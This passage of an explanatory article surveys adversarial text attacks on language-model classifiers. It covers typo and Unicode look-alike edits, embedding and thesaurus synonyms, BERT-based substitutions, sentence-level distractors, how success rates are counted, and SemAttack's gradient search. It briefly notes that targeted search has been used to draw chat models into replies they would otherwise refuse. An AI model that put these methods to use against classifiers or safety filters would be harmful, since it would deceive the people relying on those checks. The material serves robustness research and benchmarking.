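# Adversarial text attacks on language models: perturbation functions, the failures they reveal, and how robustness is compared

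## What an adversarial text attack is and how its success is counted

An adversarial text attack makes small edits to a text so that a language model gives a wrong answer about it, while a person still reads the text the same way. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for running such attacks, shows a typical case. A classifier rates the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "perfect" is replaced with "spotless", the same classifier rates the phrase as negative with 100% confidence, though few readers would change their mind about the film.

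Ordinary test scores don't reveal this kind of failure. Test accuracy is an average over texts that somebody happened to collect, and a model can do well on that average by relying on superficial cues that work most of the time, as Jia and Liang pointed out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). An attack searches for texts on which relying on such a cue gives the wrong answer.

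### From a text to an answer

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which became a standard target for attacks, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words and most misspelled ones break into several. This is part of why a one-letter typo can matter, since the model receives a different sequence of tokens even though a person still recognizes the word.

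The model then represents each token as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Its layers combine the embeddings and produce logits, which are raw scores, one for each possible answer. For a classifier $f$ with $C$ labels, the logits for a text $x$ are a vector $f(x) \in \mathbb{R}^C$, and the answer is the label with the largest logit, $\arg\max f(x)$. A standard formula called softmax rescales logits into probabilities, such as the 99% above. An edit to a correctly classified text causes an error only if another label's logit ends up above the correct label's.

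There are two common ways to turn a language model into a classifier. The older one is fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues first pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the original tokens. For each task, they then added a small output layer with one row of weights per label and trained all the parameters on labelled examples. The resulting model does one task and always returns one logit per label.

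A chat model can classify text without a new layer, because the user describes the task in a prompt and the model writes its answer. The sentiment prompt in *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024), for instance, tells the model to analyse the tone of a statement and respond with either "positive" or "negative". A chat model's logits give a score for every token in its vocabulary that could come next, and the researcher has to find the label in the text the model generates. The researcher also needs a rule for scoring answers that match neither label, such as "mixed".

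### The recurring tasks

Attack studies often reuse the same few datasets. Five of those below belong to *GLUE*, a suite of nine English sentence-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built from existing data. Three of the datasets are for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Possible answers |
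|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 |
| Yelp | How favourable a customer review is | 5 star ratings, or 2 in studies that only separate positive from negative |
| SNLI | Whether a sentence follows from an image caption, contradicts it, or neither | 3 |
| MNLI | The same, for sentences from ten sources, among them fiction, government reports and transcribed speech | 3 |
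| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another, in news and Wikipedia text | 2 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | 2 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing | 2 |
| MMLU | Which option answers an exam question, in subjects from law to physics | 4 |

### The four choices behind an attack

Morris and colleagues take attacks apart into a goal, a transformation that proposes edits, constraints that rule some of the edits out, and a search method. The transformation and the constraints together settle which edits the attacker may use, and one can treat them as a single object, a perturbation function: a rule that takes a token and returns the set of replacements allowed for it, its candidate set. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) use the term this way in *SemAttack*, where the candidates for "experienced", in a sentence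 about experienced sales staff, include "skilled" and "trained". (Attacks that add whole sentences don't fit this mould, since they replace nothing.)

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance, such as five stars for a one-star review. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted goal can't be easier, and *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) uses untargeted attacks because they are relatively easy. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that the difference disappears when there are only two labels, because only one wrong answer is possible. A targeted result on the five-star version of Yelp therefore has no counterpart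 on the two-label version. Researchers have also used targeted search to try to get chat models to give replies they would otherwise refuse for safety reasons.

The search is necessary because there are too many combinations to try them all. If each word in a 20-word review can stay or be replaced by any of ten candidates, there are $11^{20}$ versions of the review, about $7 \times 10^{20}$. A common shortcut is to start with the words that matter most. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the right label falls. They then replace words in that order, one at a time, until the model's answer changes. This attack, TextFooler, needed 166 queries on average for a short film review when the target was BERT. What a failed attack means also depends on how long the search ran. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of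 NLP Models* caps its attack at 200 queries when generating training data and at 2,000 when measuring robustness, so an attack that fails under the lower cap might succeed under the higher one.

The attacker's access to the model determines which searches are possible. In a white-box setting, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient gives, for each number in the input, how fast the model's error would grow if that number changed, so the attacker can rank all the candidate edits with a single backward pass through the model. The ranking is approximate because, as Roth and colleagues point out, it assumes that the error changes almost linearly around the original text, which probably isn't true, though the search usually succeeds anyway.

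In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to learn by querying it. Some outputs contain more information than others. TextFooler uses the model's confidence scores as well as its label, and Jia and Liang restricted one of their attacks to four of their sixteen models because not all of the others exposed a probability distribution over answers. The most restrictive setting is zero-query transfer, in which the attacker never queries the tested model during the attack. The attacker makes adversarial texts against an accessible surrogate model, then tries the finished texts on the tested model.

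### Why text is harder than images

The idea came from computer vision. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example in which a faint layer of noise changes a classifier's answer for a photograph from "pig" to "airliner", although a person can't tell the two pictures apart. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift each number in the direction the gradient indicates, by an amount too small to see.

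Text can't be shifted by an arbitrarily small amount, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". Following a gradient in embedding space usually leads to a point where no token lies, so the attacker has to use a real token nearby. Any edit is also visible. A "small" change to text therefore has to be defined differently, and TextAttack's documentation distinguishes two definitions in use. Some attacks aim for visual similarity and change a few characters, often to imitate typos. Others aim for similarity of meaning and produce something like a paraphrase.

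Neither one guarantees that the right answer stays the same. Jia and Liang observed that changing even one word of a paragraph can drastically alter its meaning. Suppose an attack changes "good" to "bad" and the classifier switches its answer to "negative". The classifier is now correct, but an automatic count that still uses the old label records a successful attack. Whether human readers judge that the original answer is still correct for the perturbed text is therefore a separate question, called validity.

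Jia and Liang avoided the problem by leaving the original text unchanged. They added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph that shared words with the question but didn't answer it. The average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of sixteen reading-comprehension models fell from 75% to 36%. The models treated an irrelevant sentence as relevant, which Jia and Liang call overstability. Typo and synonym attacks test for the opposite weakness, oversensitivity to changes that preserve meaning. Later in 2017, *HotFlip* used gradients to choose single-character swaps against a character-level classifier. BERT arrived in 2018 with record scores on GLUE, and attacks on it soon followed: TextFooler in 2019, then BERT-ATTACK, in which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used one copy of BERT to propose replacements that mislead another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021),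 in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks and had human annotators filter the results to create a benchmark. Attention has since moved to much larger models, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models*, still list standardized benchmarking as an open problem.

### Counting successes

Some of the difficulty in comparing studies is plain arithmetic. Let $D$ be the set of test texts. For each text $x$ with correct label $y$, let $x'$ be the version that the attack produces, and let $y^*$ be the wrong label that a targeted attacker has chosen. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The untargeted and targeted success rates, in the form used for SemAttack, are

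$$\text{USR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[\arg\max f(x') \neq y], \qquad \text{TSR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[\arg\max f(x') = y^*].$$

Robust accuracy is the share of perturbed texts that the model still gets right, and the perturbation rate is the percentage of words or tokens that the attack changed:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[\arg\max f(x') = y], \qquad \text{perturbation rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{tokens changed}}{\text{tokens in } x}.$$

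If both sums run over the same texts, robust accuracy is simply $1 - \text{USR}$.

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to give five stars to ten reviews whose correct ratings are all lower. Before the attack, the classifier rates eight of them correctly. The attack makes it misclassify six of those eight, three of them as five stars. The two reviews it misclassified before the attack are still misclassified afterward, but neither as five stars.

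| | Over all ten reviews | Over the eight it first got right |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success rate | 8/10 = 80% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Targeted success rate | 3/10 = 30% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The same attack on the same classifier gives different success rates depending on whether the two inputs it already misclassified are counted. Counting all ten inputs raises the untargeted rate, because those two count as successes without any edit. It lowers the targeted rate, because neither was given the label the attacker wanted, so they add to the denominator but not to the successes. If the classifier had already given one of them five stars, that input would have counted as a targeted success too.

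For the untargeted case there is a simple conversion. Write $a$ for the accuracy on clean texts and $s$ for the success rate over the texts the model first got right. As long as old mistakes stay mistakes,

$$\text{USR over all texts} = 1 - a(1 - s).$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $s = 0.75$ this gives 80%, as in the table. With $s = 0$, when the attack never succeeds, it gives $1 - a$, or 20%. An all-texts rate therefore overstates an attack's success most when the classifier was already inaccurate. Robust accuracy here is $a(1 - s)$, or 20%. The performance drop rate, which is the accuracy lost as a fraction of clean accuracy, is $(80 - 20)/80$, or 75%, the same as $s$.

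Some papers calculate an attack's success rate over only the texts that the model first classified correctly, while others include every text. *Adversarial GLUE*, by Wang and colleagues, uses the first method. (Its printed formula divides by zero for texts the model first got wrong; the sensible reading leaves those out.) A year later, the same two lead authors counted every text in *SemAttack*, where the best untargeted success rate against BERT on Yelp, 97.6%, and the classifier's remaining accuracy, 2.4%, add up to 100%. The TextAttack library skips texts that the model already has wrong. Its documentation gives an example of a character-editing attack on 200 film reviews, 43 of which the classifier misjudges before the attack. The attack flips 128 of the remaining 157, so the library reports a success rate of 81.5% and an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. If all 200 reviews were included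 and the 43 initial errors counted as successes, the success rate would be 85.5%.

The perturbation rate also needs careful reading, because a lower percentage can mean more edits when the text is longer. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT, it changed 16.7% of the words in short film reviews and only 6.1% in long ones from the film site IMDB. The short reviews average 20 words and the long ones 215, so the attack changed roughly three words per short review and thirteen per long one. Studies also differ in how much change they allow. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues discarded any text from a word-level attack in which more than 15% of the words had changed. TextFooler's average rate on the short film reviews exceeds that limit.

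## Perturbation functions: which edits an attack may make

The perturbation function can be chosen separately from the search, since, as *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) points out, any search can work with any source of candidates. But the source greatly affects how often an attack succeeds. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) ran the same greedy search against the same BERT classifier with three different sources, and the success rate on SST-2 ranged from 56% to 75%.

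More candidates give the search more chances to find an error, but they also include more words that change the text's meaning. When Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on one of their functions, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes that human readers judged valid fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Each function below is a different attempt to produce many candidates that preserve the text's meaning.

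### Typos and look-alike characters

A typo function depends only on a word's spelling. The usual reference is the TextBugger attack (Li, Ji et al., 2018), which generates five candidate replacements for each word, four by changing characters and one by substituting a related word.

| Edit | Rule | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space inside the word | f oolish |
| Delete | Remove a random letter, but not the first or the last | folish |
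| Swap | Exchange two adjacent letters, but not the first or the last | fooilsh |
| Substitute a character | Use a look-alike character or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Substitute the word | Use one of the five nearest words in a word embedding | silly |

There are limits on word length. Li and colleagues insert spaces only into words shorter than six characters, because a longer word might split into two real words, and they swap letters only in words of more than four. ("Foolish" has seven letters, so their own example breaks the rule for spaces.)

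Many classifiers of that time looked up whole words in a fixed dictionary and gave every string outside it the same "unknown" vector. A dictionary contains very few of the $26^7$ (about 8 billion) possible seven-letter strings, so almost any misspelling of "foolish" is replaced by that vector. BERT receives the pieces of a misspelled word instead, so misspellings have a less drastic effect.

These edits are meant to preserve meaning because people can usually still read a word after a few characters change. This works less well when an edit produces another real word. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), which uses four similar edits with random letters, warns that none of them guarantees a misspelling. For example, deleting one letter from "friend" gives "fiend".

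*CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a database of altered spellings that people actually wrote, raises a different objection. Attack designers based edits like "demorcats" and "dem0cr@ts" on known weaknesses of models, not on observations of how people write. A high success rate with such edits therefore shows that a weakness exists, but is little evidence of how often ordinary writing triggers it.

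Other edits are harder to see or invisible. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it, and it includes spaces of zero width. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured how many right answers models lost under 16 conditions of this kind. One fine-tuned model lost 72% of its right answers when a zero-width space followed every character, 71% when the letters were full-width, and 57% when a Cyrillic look-alike replaced every letter that has one. It lost 5.7% when Cyrillic look-alikes replaced only a tenth of the letters, and 2.6% when the edit added a character that reverses the direction of the text.

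The size of the loss closely followed the number of extra tokens the edit produced, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.96 for the three models that *Antares-Smaug* tested. This fits the idea that broken tokenization causes the loss, but the correlation alone can't establish that, because some of the heavier conditions also alter more characters.

Unicode also contains several complete alphabets of styled letters, such as bold 𝐟𝐨𝐨𝐥𝐢𝐬𝐡 and full-width ｆｏｏｌｉｓｈ, which people use to decorate social media posts. Readers see ordinary words in an odd font, but computers encode the styled letters as different characters. *Style Attack Disguise* (2025) attributes models' errors on such text to processing these characters as distinct tokens. The attack uses stylistic fonts and font-like emoji against sentiment classifiers and translation systems. It has a light version that needs fewer queries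 and a strong version that succeeds more often.

Current chat models have the same weakness. *TinyAttack* (Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu, 2026) applied five Unicode styles that change how a text looks but not its wording or grammar. It tested open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families and closed models from the Gemini and GPT families on a range of language tasks. Performance dropped by 29–92% on the open models and by 6–88.5% on the closed ones. At least one closed model therefore held up well in at least one case, but the largest drops were similar for both groups, so being closed does not in itself protect a model.

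Styled letters can't accidentally spell a different word, so they preserve the meaning better than typos do. The drawbacks for an attacker are that readers notice them immediately and software can convert many of them back to plain letters before the model receives the text.

### Neighbours in a word embedding

To find "silly" as a replacement for "foolish", an attack needs some representation of meaning, because the two spellings are unrelated. A common one is a static word embedding, which gives each word a single vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. A program learns these vectors by analyzing which words occur near one another in a large collection of text. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

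For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues start with up to 50 words whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. They discard any word with a different part of speech. They then put each remaining candidate into the sentence and keep it only if the new sentence is similar enough to the old one, which they measure with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector.

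Antonyms cause trouble for this approach. As *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains, "hot" and "cold" get similar vectors because they appear in nearly the same contexts, such as "The water is hot" and "The water is cold". Li and colleagues ran into this problem when designing TextBugger, because the nearest neighbour of "worst" in the word2vec embedding was "better". They switched to the GloVe embedding and wrote that a word's five nearest neighbours in it were guaranteed to be similar in meaning.

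Replacing a word with one of its neighbours in embedding space may not preserve the meaning of a text. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive" as GloVe neighbours of "expensive". Swapping "expensive" for "inexpensive" in a complaint about prices can change the correct answer.

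Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts an existing embedding with the help of word lists. Write $d(u,w) = 1 - \cos(v_u, v_w)$ for the distance between two words before the adjustment and $d'(u,w)$ for the distance afterward. Let $A$ be a list of antonym pairs, $S$ a list of synonym pairs, and $N(u)$ the words that were originally within a distance of 0.2 from $u$. The procedure then looks for new vectors that minimize

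$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max\big(0,\, 1 - d'(u,w)\big) \;+\; \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d'(u,w) \;+\; \sum_{u}\sum_{w\in N(u)} \max\big(0,\, d'(u,w) - d(u,w)\big).$$

The antonym sum penalizes every antonym pair whose vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. The synonym sum pulls synonyms together. The last sum penalizes moving old neighbours apart, to preserve most of the embedding's original information about words on neither list. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterward, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

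TextFooler uses counter-fitted word vectors. If counter-fitting has pushed the vectors of two antonyms to right angles, their cosine similarity is 0, below TextFooler's threshold of 0.7, so neither word can be a candidate to replace the other. The part-of-speech filter prevents swaps between words such as "afford", a verb, and "expensive", an adjective.

Counter-fitting is limited by its word lists, though. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Some of the improvement spread to pairs on neither list, but "dinner" and "breakfast" were still too close. For languages without such lists, *A Hybrid Protocol*, which builds a corpus of Turkish word relations, trains a classifier to distinguish synonyms from antonyms and from words that merely share a category.

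Two studies that both report results for "TextFooler" may have allowed different edits, because an attack's name doesn't fully determine its candidate set. In the settings that Morris and colleagues give for the TextAttack library's version of TextFooler, the similarity threshold is 0.5, and nouns and verbs may replace each other. Jin and colleagues note that a lower threshold gives more varied candidates but makes the altered sentence less similar to the original.

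### Dictionaries and knowledge bases

Another way to avoid antonyms is to take synonyms from a hand-compiled source such as WordNet, a lexical database that groups words into synonym sets, one for each meaning. SemAttack, by Wang and colleagues, collects the members of all of a word's synonym sets. It leaves out WordNet's broader and narrower terms because those lead to odd replacements such as "rank" for "fifth".

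Synonyms need an extra filtering step when a word can be more than one part of speech. "Use" can be a noun with the synonym "exploitation" or a verb with the synonym "practice", and putting the noun where the verb belongs produces nonsense. SemAttack's filter keeps only the synonyms whose part of speech is the most common among those it found. This is crude because it ignores the sentence. If most of a word's synonyms are verbs but the sentence uses the word as a noun, the filter discards the synonyms that would have fitted.

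The bigger limitation is that thesauruses contain few synonyms. WordNet supplied an average of 2.38 candidates per token in SemAttack and between 3.1 and 3.6 per word in Zang and colleagues' experiments, where it had none for "pie". It also lacks synonyms for many proper nouns.

Zang and colleagues instead used HowNet, which breaks meanings down into sememes, the smallest units of meaning. HowNet describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes and labels each sense of a word separately. Their function, part of an attack called SememePSO, lets one word replace another if any sense of the first has the same sememes as any sense of the second. It replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, keeps the part of speech the same, and adjusts the new word's ending to fit the grammar. It yields 11 to 14 candidates per word.

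In a sentence about a woman who breaks a pie dish, the sememe function finds more than 55 candidate substitutes for "pie", including "cake", "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". An embedding combined with a language-model filter finds six, including "shoemaker". Zang and colleagues treat the example as a success for sememes. For sentiment analysis it mostly is, because changing "pie dish" to "ham dish" does not make a film review more or less favourable.

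Word substitutions change the right answer more easily in natural language inference. For example, "A man is eating pie" follows from "A man is eating a pie", but it no longer follows if "pie" is replaced with "ham" in the second sentence only. The sememe function returns the same candidates in both tasks, but whether they preserve the right answer depends on the task.

### Predictions from a masked language model

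The functions described so far propose the same candidates for a word wherever it occurs, though a later filter may remove some of them. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words, so it can instead propose candidates that fit the surrounding sentence.

For BERT-ATTACK, Li and colleagues feed the sentence to an ordinary copy of BERT and take its $K$ most probable predictions at each position. According to Wang and colleagues, $K = 48$. The attack leaves the word to be replaced visible, although BERT was trained to predict hidden words, because this keeps the predictions closer to the word's meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", the remaining words would fit "dog" equally well. Leaving the word visible also takes less computation, because a single pass through BERT provides candidates for every position.

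When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, BERT predicts substitutes for each piece separately. With $K$ candidates per piece, a word of $t$ pieces has $K^t$ possible combinations. If $K = 48$, there are 2,304 combinations for two pieces and 110,592 for three. BERT-ATTACK joins each combination back into a word, ranks the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the language model, and keeps the $K$ with the lowest perplexity.

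BERT's predictions usually fit the grammar and context, so the attack doesn't need a part-of-speech tagger or most other filters. But a replacement can fit the context and still reverse the meaning, since "the food was good" and "the food was bad" are equally fluent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, and for sentiment tasks they remove antonyms with a dictionary. They describe this filter only for sentiment, though antonyms can also change the right answer in natural language inference. When Wang and colleagues ran BERT-ATTACK, it replaced some words with their antonyms, which they attribute to the large number of candidates.

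### Contextual clusters

SemAttack's own contribution also uses BERT, but to compare uses of words rather than to make predictions. A static embedding has the same vector for "experienced" in "what I've experienced here" and "experienced sales staff", while BERT produces a different vector in each sentence. Wang and colleagues build and query a collection of these BERT vectors in four steps.

1. They take the 22,271 words in BERT's English vocabulary and find up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each.
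2. They run every sentence through BERT and store the vector of the word in question. This gives 2,181,622 vectors, about 98 per word, each of which represents one use of one word.
3. To find candidates for a word in a new sentence, they run that sentence through BERT and look up the 700 stored vectors closest to the word's vector.
4. They count how often each word occurs among those 700 and keep the words that occur more than eight times.

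If $N_{700}(e)$ is the set of the 700 nearest stored vectors to the word's contextual vector $e$, the candidate set is

$$\mathcal{F}_C(e) = \big\{\, w : \text{more than 8 of the vectors in } N_{700}(e) \text{ are uses of } w \,\big\}.$$

The frequency filter is meant to remove noise. A word that appears once among 700 neighbours may be there because of a single strange sentence, while nine appearances suggest that people regularly use it in a similar way. The filter also limits the number of candidates to 77, the most words that can each appear nine times in a list of 700. The average number of candidates is far lower, at 4.46.

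One review in the Yelp data contains the sentence "You don't know what I've experienced here." The vectors near this use of "experienced" belong to words like "saw", "witnessed" and "encountered", and the attack replaces the word with "encountered". Another review recommends that a business "hire experienced sales rep". Here the neighbours include "trained", "expert" and "skilled", and the attack substitutes "skilled". Both reviews are one-star complaints, and each replacement alone makes the BERT classifier predict five stars.

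This function takes the surrounding sentence as input as well as the token, but it needs neither a thesaurus nor a part-of-speech tagger. It doesn't guarantee that a word's neighbours share its meaning. For "keyboard" in the musical sense, the neighbours include "violin", "guitarist" and "drummer", words that occur in writing about bands. Replacing "keyboard" with "violin" in "She plays the keyboard" gives a sensible sentence, though it may be false, but replacing it with "drummer" gives one that doesn't make sense. The contextual vectors separate the senses of a word better than a static embedding does, but they still mix similarity of meaning with similarity of topic.

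### Combining functions, and the size of the search

An attack can combine several perturbation functions. SemAttack can take the union of its typo, WordNet and contextual candidates, which helps partly because one function can supply candidates where another has none. "Pie" has no synonyms in WordNet, but an attacker can still misspell it. Wang and colleagues add that a defence built against typos does nothing against synonyms. In their white-box test on Yelp, the untargeted success rate against BERT rose from 91.3% with the best single function to 97.6% with all three.

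The three functions produce an average of 5.03, 2.38 and 4.46 candidates per token, and their combination produces 11.87. This is exactly the sum of the three, so either the functions almost never produce the same word or the count includes duplicates.

The earlier figure of $11^{20}$ versions for a 20-word review assumed ten candidates per word. With SemAttack's 11.87 and BERT-ATTACK's 48, the same calculation gives

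$$(1 + 11.87)^{20} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{22}, \qquad (1 + 48)^{20} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{33}.$$

Going from 12 candidates per word to BERT-ATTACK's 48 multiplies the number of versions by about 400 billion. Both version counts are upper estimates. BERT-ATTACK filters its 48 predictions, which leaves fewer candidates. In SemAttack, the number of candidates varies from word to word, and for a fixed average, the number of versions is largest when every word has the same number of candidates.

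Attacks rarely use this much freedom, because a text in which every word has changed no longer resembles the original. Suppose that at most three of the 20 words may change, which is the 15% limit that Wang and colleagues used for word-level attacks in *Adversarial GLUE*. With $n$ candidates per word, the number of versions is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k} n^k,$$

which comes to about 1.9 million for $n = 11.87$ and 127 million for $n = 48$. The larger candidate set now offers only about 65 times as many versions. Limiting how many words may change shrinks the search far more than limiting the candidates does, though it doesn't help with meaning if one of the three permitted changes is an antonym. A small, clean candidate set is useful mainly because it makes each individual change safer.

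### The Chinese versions

Most of these functions rely on an alphabet. Chinese has thousands of characters, about a hundred times as many as English, and replacing one at random would often produce gibberish. Wang and colleagues therefore imitate the mistakes that people make. Their Chinese typo function replaces a character with one that has the same pronunciation or one that has a similar shape, using a list of similar shapes that covers more than 9,000 common characters. Many people type Chinese by entering the pronunciation and picking a character from a menu, so a typing mistake can produce a different character that sounds the same.

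Because so many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, the function allows at most five replacements for each character. If a character has more than one pronunciation, the function uses only one. In one example, the headline is a question about what can attract "our overseas students". Replacing 什 with 甚, which sounds the same in this word, changes the classifier's label from education news to entertainment news. A Chinese reader would hardly notice the replacement.

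The WordNet and contextual functions carry over with different data, and the balance between them changes completely.

| Average candidates per token | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and look-alikes | 5.03 | 8.53 |
| WordNet synonyms | 2.38 | 0.27 |
| Contextual clusters | 4.46 | 17.06 |

An average of 0.27 means that at least 73% of the Chinese tokens have no synonym candidate. The Chinese WordNet contains much less hand-entered knowledge, so the contextual function has to supply the missing candidates. It uses 5,178 tokens and 508,619 stored vectors, and it keeps a candidate that appears more than five times among the 700 neighbours, while the English version requires more than eight. The lower threshold probably accounts for some of the extra candidates. Since no person has checked them, it isn't clear that having 17 instead of four helps preserve meaning.

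### Functions that act on whole sentences

An attack can also change a whole sentence rather than individual words. The perturbation function then takes a sentence and returns a set of new sentences. *Adversarial GLUE* includes several functions of this type.

Syntactic paraphrase changes a sentence's structure while trying to keep its content. SCPN, one program that Wang and colleagues use, takes a sentence and a template for the grammatical structure the paraphrase should have. One neural network fills in the template to make a complete parse, and another writes a sentence that matches it. Using the ten most common templates from a large corpus of paraphrases gives each sentence up to ten candidates. T3, a white-box method, instead makes small changes to the vector at the root of the sentence's syntax tree and generates a sentence from the result. The AdvFever attack uses handwritten rules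 to turn sentences of certain forms into equivalent ones.

The handwritten rules are the safest of these, but they apply only to sentences that match their patterns. A neural paraphraser can handle almost any sentence, but its design doesn't prevent it from dropping a detail or changing who did what. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues compared each altered sentence with its original using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity, and kept the altered sentences that scored highest. Zang and colleagues object that sentence-level attacks tend to produce texts very different from the original, with no guarantee that the correct answer stays the same.

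Appending a distractor avoids most of this, because the original words all stay in place. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences are the best-known case. Other distractors are obviously irrelevant. One method adds "and true is true" five times to the end of the second sentence of an inference pair, which adds nothing logically but might confuse a model that relies on particular words. Another adds random web links and user handles. In one example from *Adversarial GLUE*, the question asks for the population of the Dutch Republic before a wave of emigration, and the accompanying sentence doesn't contain the answer. After the attack adds a meaningless link to the question, the models wrongly predict that the sentence contains the answer.

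Whether a distractor is harmless depends on the task, as with "ham" and "pie". In the Quora task, adding material to one of the two questions could make the correct answer "no". Wang and colleagues did not apply distractors to that task.

The newest functions use a large language model to make the edits. PromptAttack, for example, instructs a chat model to rewrite a text so that the model's own classification of it changes. The instruction can specify typos, synonyms or a complete paraphrase, so one model can replace all the separate functions above. However, the candidate set consists of whatever the model might write, so an attacker cannot list it in advance or calculate the size of the search with a formula like those above. Only the wording of the instruction and any check the attacker applies to the finished text protect the meaning.

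## Experiments with full access to the model

A white-box attacker can follow the model's gradient through embedding space, but the resulting point almost never matches the embedding of a real word. White-box attacks on text differ mainly in how they convert that point into real words.

### How SemAttack searches

SemAttack looks for a mistake in embedding space and goes back to real words after every step. Wang and colleagues freeze the classifier and add a perturbation $e^*$ to the text's embeddings $e$. The perturbation starts at zero, and the attack adjusts it to minimize

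$$\mathcal{L}(e^*) = \|e^*\|_p + c \cdot g(x').$$

The norm $\|e^*\|_p$ is the size of the perturbation. The attack term $g(x')$ measures how far the classifier is from making the desired mistake on the altered text $x'$, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of this term relative to the norm.

For a targeted attack with target class $t$, and for an untargeted attack on a text with correct class $y$, the attack terms are

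$$g_{\text{targeted}}(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f(x')_i - f(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad g_{\text{untargeted}}(x') = \max\Big(f(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} f(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Suppose there are three classes with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, class 1 is correct, and the attacker wants class 3. The targeted term is $2.0 - 0.3 = 1.7$, the gap between the highest logit and the target's. The untargeted term is only $2.0 - 1.5 = 0.5$, because any wrong class will do and class 2 is the closest. Now suppose a few edits change the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0.5. The untargeted attack has succeeded, because class 2 now has the highest logit. The targeted term is still $1.6 - 0.5 = 1.1$, now measured from class 2 instead of class 1.

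The constant $\kappa$ sets the point at which the attack term stops rewarding further progress. With $\kappa = 0$, that point is reached as soon as the classifier is wrong, and the optimizer can then improve the objective only by shrinking the perturbation. With $\kappa = 1$, it is reached when the wrong class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 1, which makes the wrong class about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. Wang and colleagues used $c = 100$ and $\kappa = 1$ on Yelp, and $c = 10{,}000$ and $\kappa = 0$ on SNLI. With $c = 100$, closing the gap between two logits by 0.01 improves the objective as much as shrinking the perturbation by one unit.

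Each round of the search has two phases. The first takes one gradient step on $e^*$. The second goes through the text token by token, adds the perturbation to the original embedding, and picks the nearest word in the candidate set:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_{w \,\in\, \mathcal{F}(x_i)} \big\| e_i + e^*_i - e(w) \big\|_p,$$

where $e(w)$ is the embedding of candidate $w$. The resulting text is the $x'$ for the next round, and the search runs for 100 rounds. The printed algorithm leaves one detail open. It writes the attack term as a function of the text after this snapping, and snapping is a jump with no useful gradient, so an implementation has to take the derivative at the level of the embeddings.

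The candidate sets that Wang and colleagues print generally include the original word, so a token whose embedding has barely moved snaps back to itself. With the ordinary Euclidean norm ($p = 2$), which they used for the main experiments, a candidate $w$ beats the original word only if

$$e^*_i \cdot \big(e(w) - e_i\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|e(w) - e_i\big\|^2.$$

The perturbation has to cover more than half the distance toward $w$, so the attack can perturb every embedding a little and still leave most words unchanged.

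### HotFlip scores real swaps instead

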